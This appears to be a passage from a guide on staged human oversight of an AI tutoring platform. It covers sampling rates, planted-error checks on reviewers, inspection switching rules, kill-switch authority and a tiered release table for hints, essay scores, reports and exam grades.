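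Sampling also finds rare dangerous messages slowly. If one hint a day is dangerous, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it each day, so readers would take about 100 days on average to see one, and by then about 100 pupils would have received one. Sampling finds common faults much faster. If all 500 of a day's hints on one question are wrong, the sample will contain about five of them.

The platform can read more of the messages that look risky, but it still needs a random sample of the rest, as New Zealand's writing test does.

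Developers can also try to predict rare failures before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad response. The highest probability grows predictably with the number of queries, so developers can forecast behaviour for up to about a thousand times more queries than they tested. This is more informative than counting failures, but someone has to specify the bad behaviour first, and the test queries must resemble what pupils will write.

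Since sampling can't rule out rare, severe failures, a platform needs protections that don't depend on having seen one. These include limits on what the tutor will discuss, the safeguarding exceptions and a fast way to stop the system.

### From prior review to immediate release

A cautious organisation could move a task to immediate release in five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable, before seeing any results.
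2. Run a trial in which tutors approve every output. Have separate readers check a random sample of those that tutors sent unchanged.
3. Freeze the model, its instructions and any routing rule, then test them on new cases.
4. Release the output to a few classes without prior review, and sample heavily.
5. Widen the release in stages, with a named person approving each one.

The separate readers in step 2 are necessary because edits show only the errors that tutors noticed. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, note that a low correction rate can mean either that the AI is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend periodic checks with planted errors. Suppose tutors correct eight wrong hints among 10,000. If they also catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the AI probably made about ten mistakes. If they catch only ten, it probably made about 40.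 Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so they can't replace the second reading.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests also recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve proposals as a formality, the AI is in practice already working without approval, and the organisation has learned little from its trial, no matter how few edits the reviewers made.

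Step 3 guards against a rule that works only on the cases used to choose it. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use one set of cases to find the policy that meets a target with the least human review, then test it unchanged on another set. They tried this with AI systems that answer questions about patients' records. Two systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. Systems that are equally accurate overall can differ in how well their confidence scores identify their mistakes, so a school that changes models can't assume its routing rule will still work.

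Tests should cover more than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests setting minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before a system leaves its pilot. A tutoring company could submit the same wrong answer twenty times and count how often the hint changes from helpful to misleading.

Factory inspection offers a model for the last step. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* summarises a military standard that allows lighter inspection after ten accepted batches in a row and ends it after a single rejection. Two rejections in five batches lead to tighter inspection, and five acceptances in a row restore the normal level.

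The ten-batch requirement matters because one good batch is weak evidence that a system is accurate. Suppose readers check 300 hints a week in one subject and accept the week if no more than three are wrong. A system with a 1% error rate would pass about 65% of weeks, but it would pass ten in a row only about 1% of the time. A system with a 0.2% error rate would pass ten in a row about 97% of the time.

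### Returning to prior review

A task should lose immediate release more easily than it gains it. The standards body ISO (2013) makes tighter inspection automatic to protect the customer, but leaves lighter inspection to the responsible authority's discretion. Weber and Taneja propose the same asymmetry for AI, in which the system demotes a task automatically when quality falls, but promotion needs both evidence and a person's recorded approval. Their small pilot measured the quality of the AI's outputs and didn't test this rule.

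Four changes should send an output back to prior review:

- The platform switches to a new model or substantially changes its instructions.
- It adds a new subject or age group.
- Someone wants to use the output for a new purpose, such as choosing a class from practice scores.
- Failures in the sample exceed the limit.

The first three apply even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old sample no longer reflects what the AI will produce or how people will use it. The Department for Education likewise expects developers to test new models before release and to review a product's stated purpose when they add features.

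Tutors can't read every hint, so returning hints to prior review means running a small trial. When the company wants to introduce a new model, it can keep the old one running for most pupils while tutors review the new one's hints in a few classes. If the current model starts failing, the platform can withdraw the affected type of hint and use approved explanations instead.

### The Singapore Consensus on relaxing approval

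The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, has a companion report on managing AI agents. It recommends matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it as an agent demonstrates reliability. The procedure above follows the same principle, but the companion report doesn't specify how many clean outputs are enough to relax approval. It acknowledges that reviewers tire of approving outputs, which is a reason to distrust a good record based on approvals alone.

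Reliability also can't settle every case. On the invented figures, hints would belong in the immediate-release tier even if the AI got a quarter of them wrong. The trial is meant to find unexpected failures, such as a hint that humiliates a pupil. For examination grades, even an excellent record might not be enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that some kinds of action should always need human authorisation. A board might put grades in that group because pupils have a right to a human decision, or because the AI company's policy requires review.

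### Who sets the tier and who can stop the system

Neither the company nor the school can set a tier well alone, because the company knows how often its AI is wrong and the school knows what it does with the results. The company should propose a tier for each use it sells, and a named senior teacher should accept or tighten it for the school. That teacher shouldn't be someone whose budget benefits from having fewer reviewers.

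Many more people should be able to stop an output than to restart it. Any tutor or teacher who sees a serious fault should be able to suspend that type of hint at once, through a control that works independently of the AI. A false alarm means that pupils get pre-approved explanations instead of those hints for an hour. Only the named owner should be able to restart the hints, after recording what was wrong.

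Organisations can face considerable financial pressure to call work low-stakes. The Austin Chronicle reports that Texas saved about $9.8 million by hiring fewer people to score its tests. That doesn't show that Texas chose the wrong system, but savings that large give an organisation a reason to underestimate harm. It can also let later review lapse once it has budgeted for the savings. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership, told the paper he worries that with AI, "People stop checking" over time.

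Some precautions reduce this pressure. The rule can define each tier by what people do with the output, so that calling an examination a "progress check" does not change its tier. The organisation can reserve part of the savings for sampling and appeals before it spends the rest. It can also publish each tier with the reasons for it and the sample results. Staff may instead be tempted to require more approval than a task needs, since managers are rarely blamed for adding an approval and pupils who wait longer for help are unlikely to complain.

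### A written rule for the four outputs

The end-of-unit report is the only one of the platform's four outputs that still needs a tier. Suppose 10% of reports are seriously wrong, each wrong report would waste 200 minutes of a pupil's time, and the teacher would later recover half of that time. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 × 0.5 = 6 minutes per report, but each review would take 10 minutes. Immediate release is therefore slightly better when the report is used to plan lessons. If the report helps decide a pupil's class and an error does 3,000 minutes of harm, the same calculation gives a saving of 90 minutes per report, so review is clearly worthwhile.

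The rule below is for the invented platform, and all its limits are invented too. These terms apply to every output:

- The deputy head owns the rule, reviews it each term and publishes any change with the reason.
- Any teacher or tutor can suspend an output. Only the deputy head can restart it.
- The platform logs every output with the versions of the model and its instructions.
- Pupils know which outputs come from AI and can report one to a named teacher, who replies within two school days.
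- When staff confirm an error, they correct it and tell every affected pupil and teacher.
- A suspected disclosure of harm goes to the safeguarding lead immediately, whatever the tier.

| Output | Tier | Reason | Checks | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths hint | Immediate release | A mistake usually wastes minutes, and a stuck pupil can't wait | Software checks the arithmetic; readers sample 300 hints a week in each subject | New model, subject or age group: trial with prior review in a few classes. More than three wrong in 300: withdraw the affected hints and use approved explanations |
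| Practice essay score | Immediate release, shown as a range | No result depends on it, and the pupil can write another draft | A teacher re-marks 50 random essays a month without seeing the scores | Use for a grade or class: a teacher marks the work first. New model or age group: trial with prior review. Ten or more misleading scores in 50: withdraw scores and keep comments |
| End-of-unit report | Immediate release to the teacher, for planning lessons only | The teacher knows the class and can change the plan | Each claim links to the pupil's answers; a second teacher checks 20 random reports per unit | Use for a grade, a class or a report to parents: a teacher compares it with the pupil's work first. New model or subject, or three seriously wrong reports in 20: prior review of all reports |
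| Final examination grade | Prior review | An error can cost a pupil a place, an appeal may come too late, and nobody needs the grade before results day | An examiner marks every script before seeing the AI's grade; a second examiner settles large differences; schools can query provisional grades for a week; appeals are free | No error rate moves grades to immediate release. New model: examiners mark without it until it passes a trial on old scripts. Examiners miss more than half of planted errors: two people mark every script |
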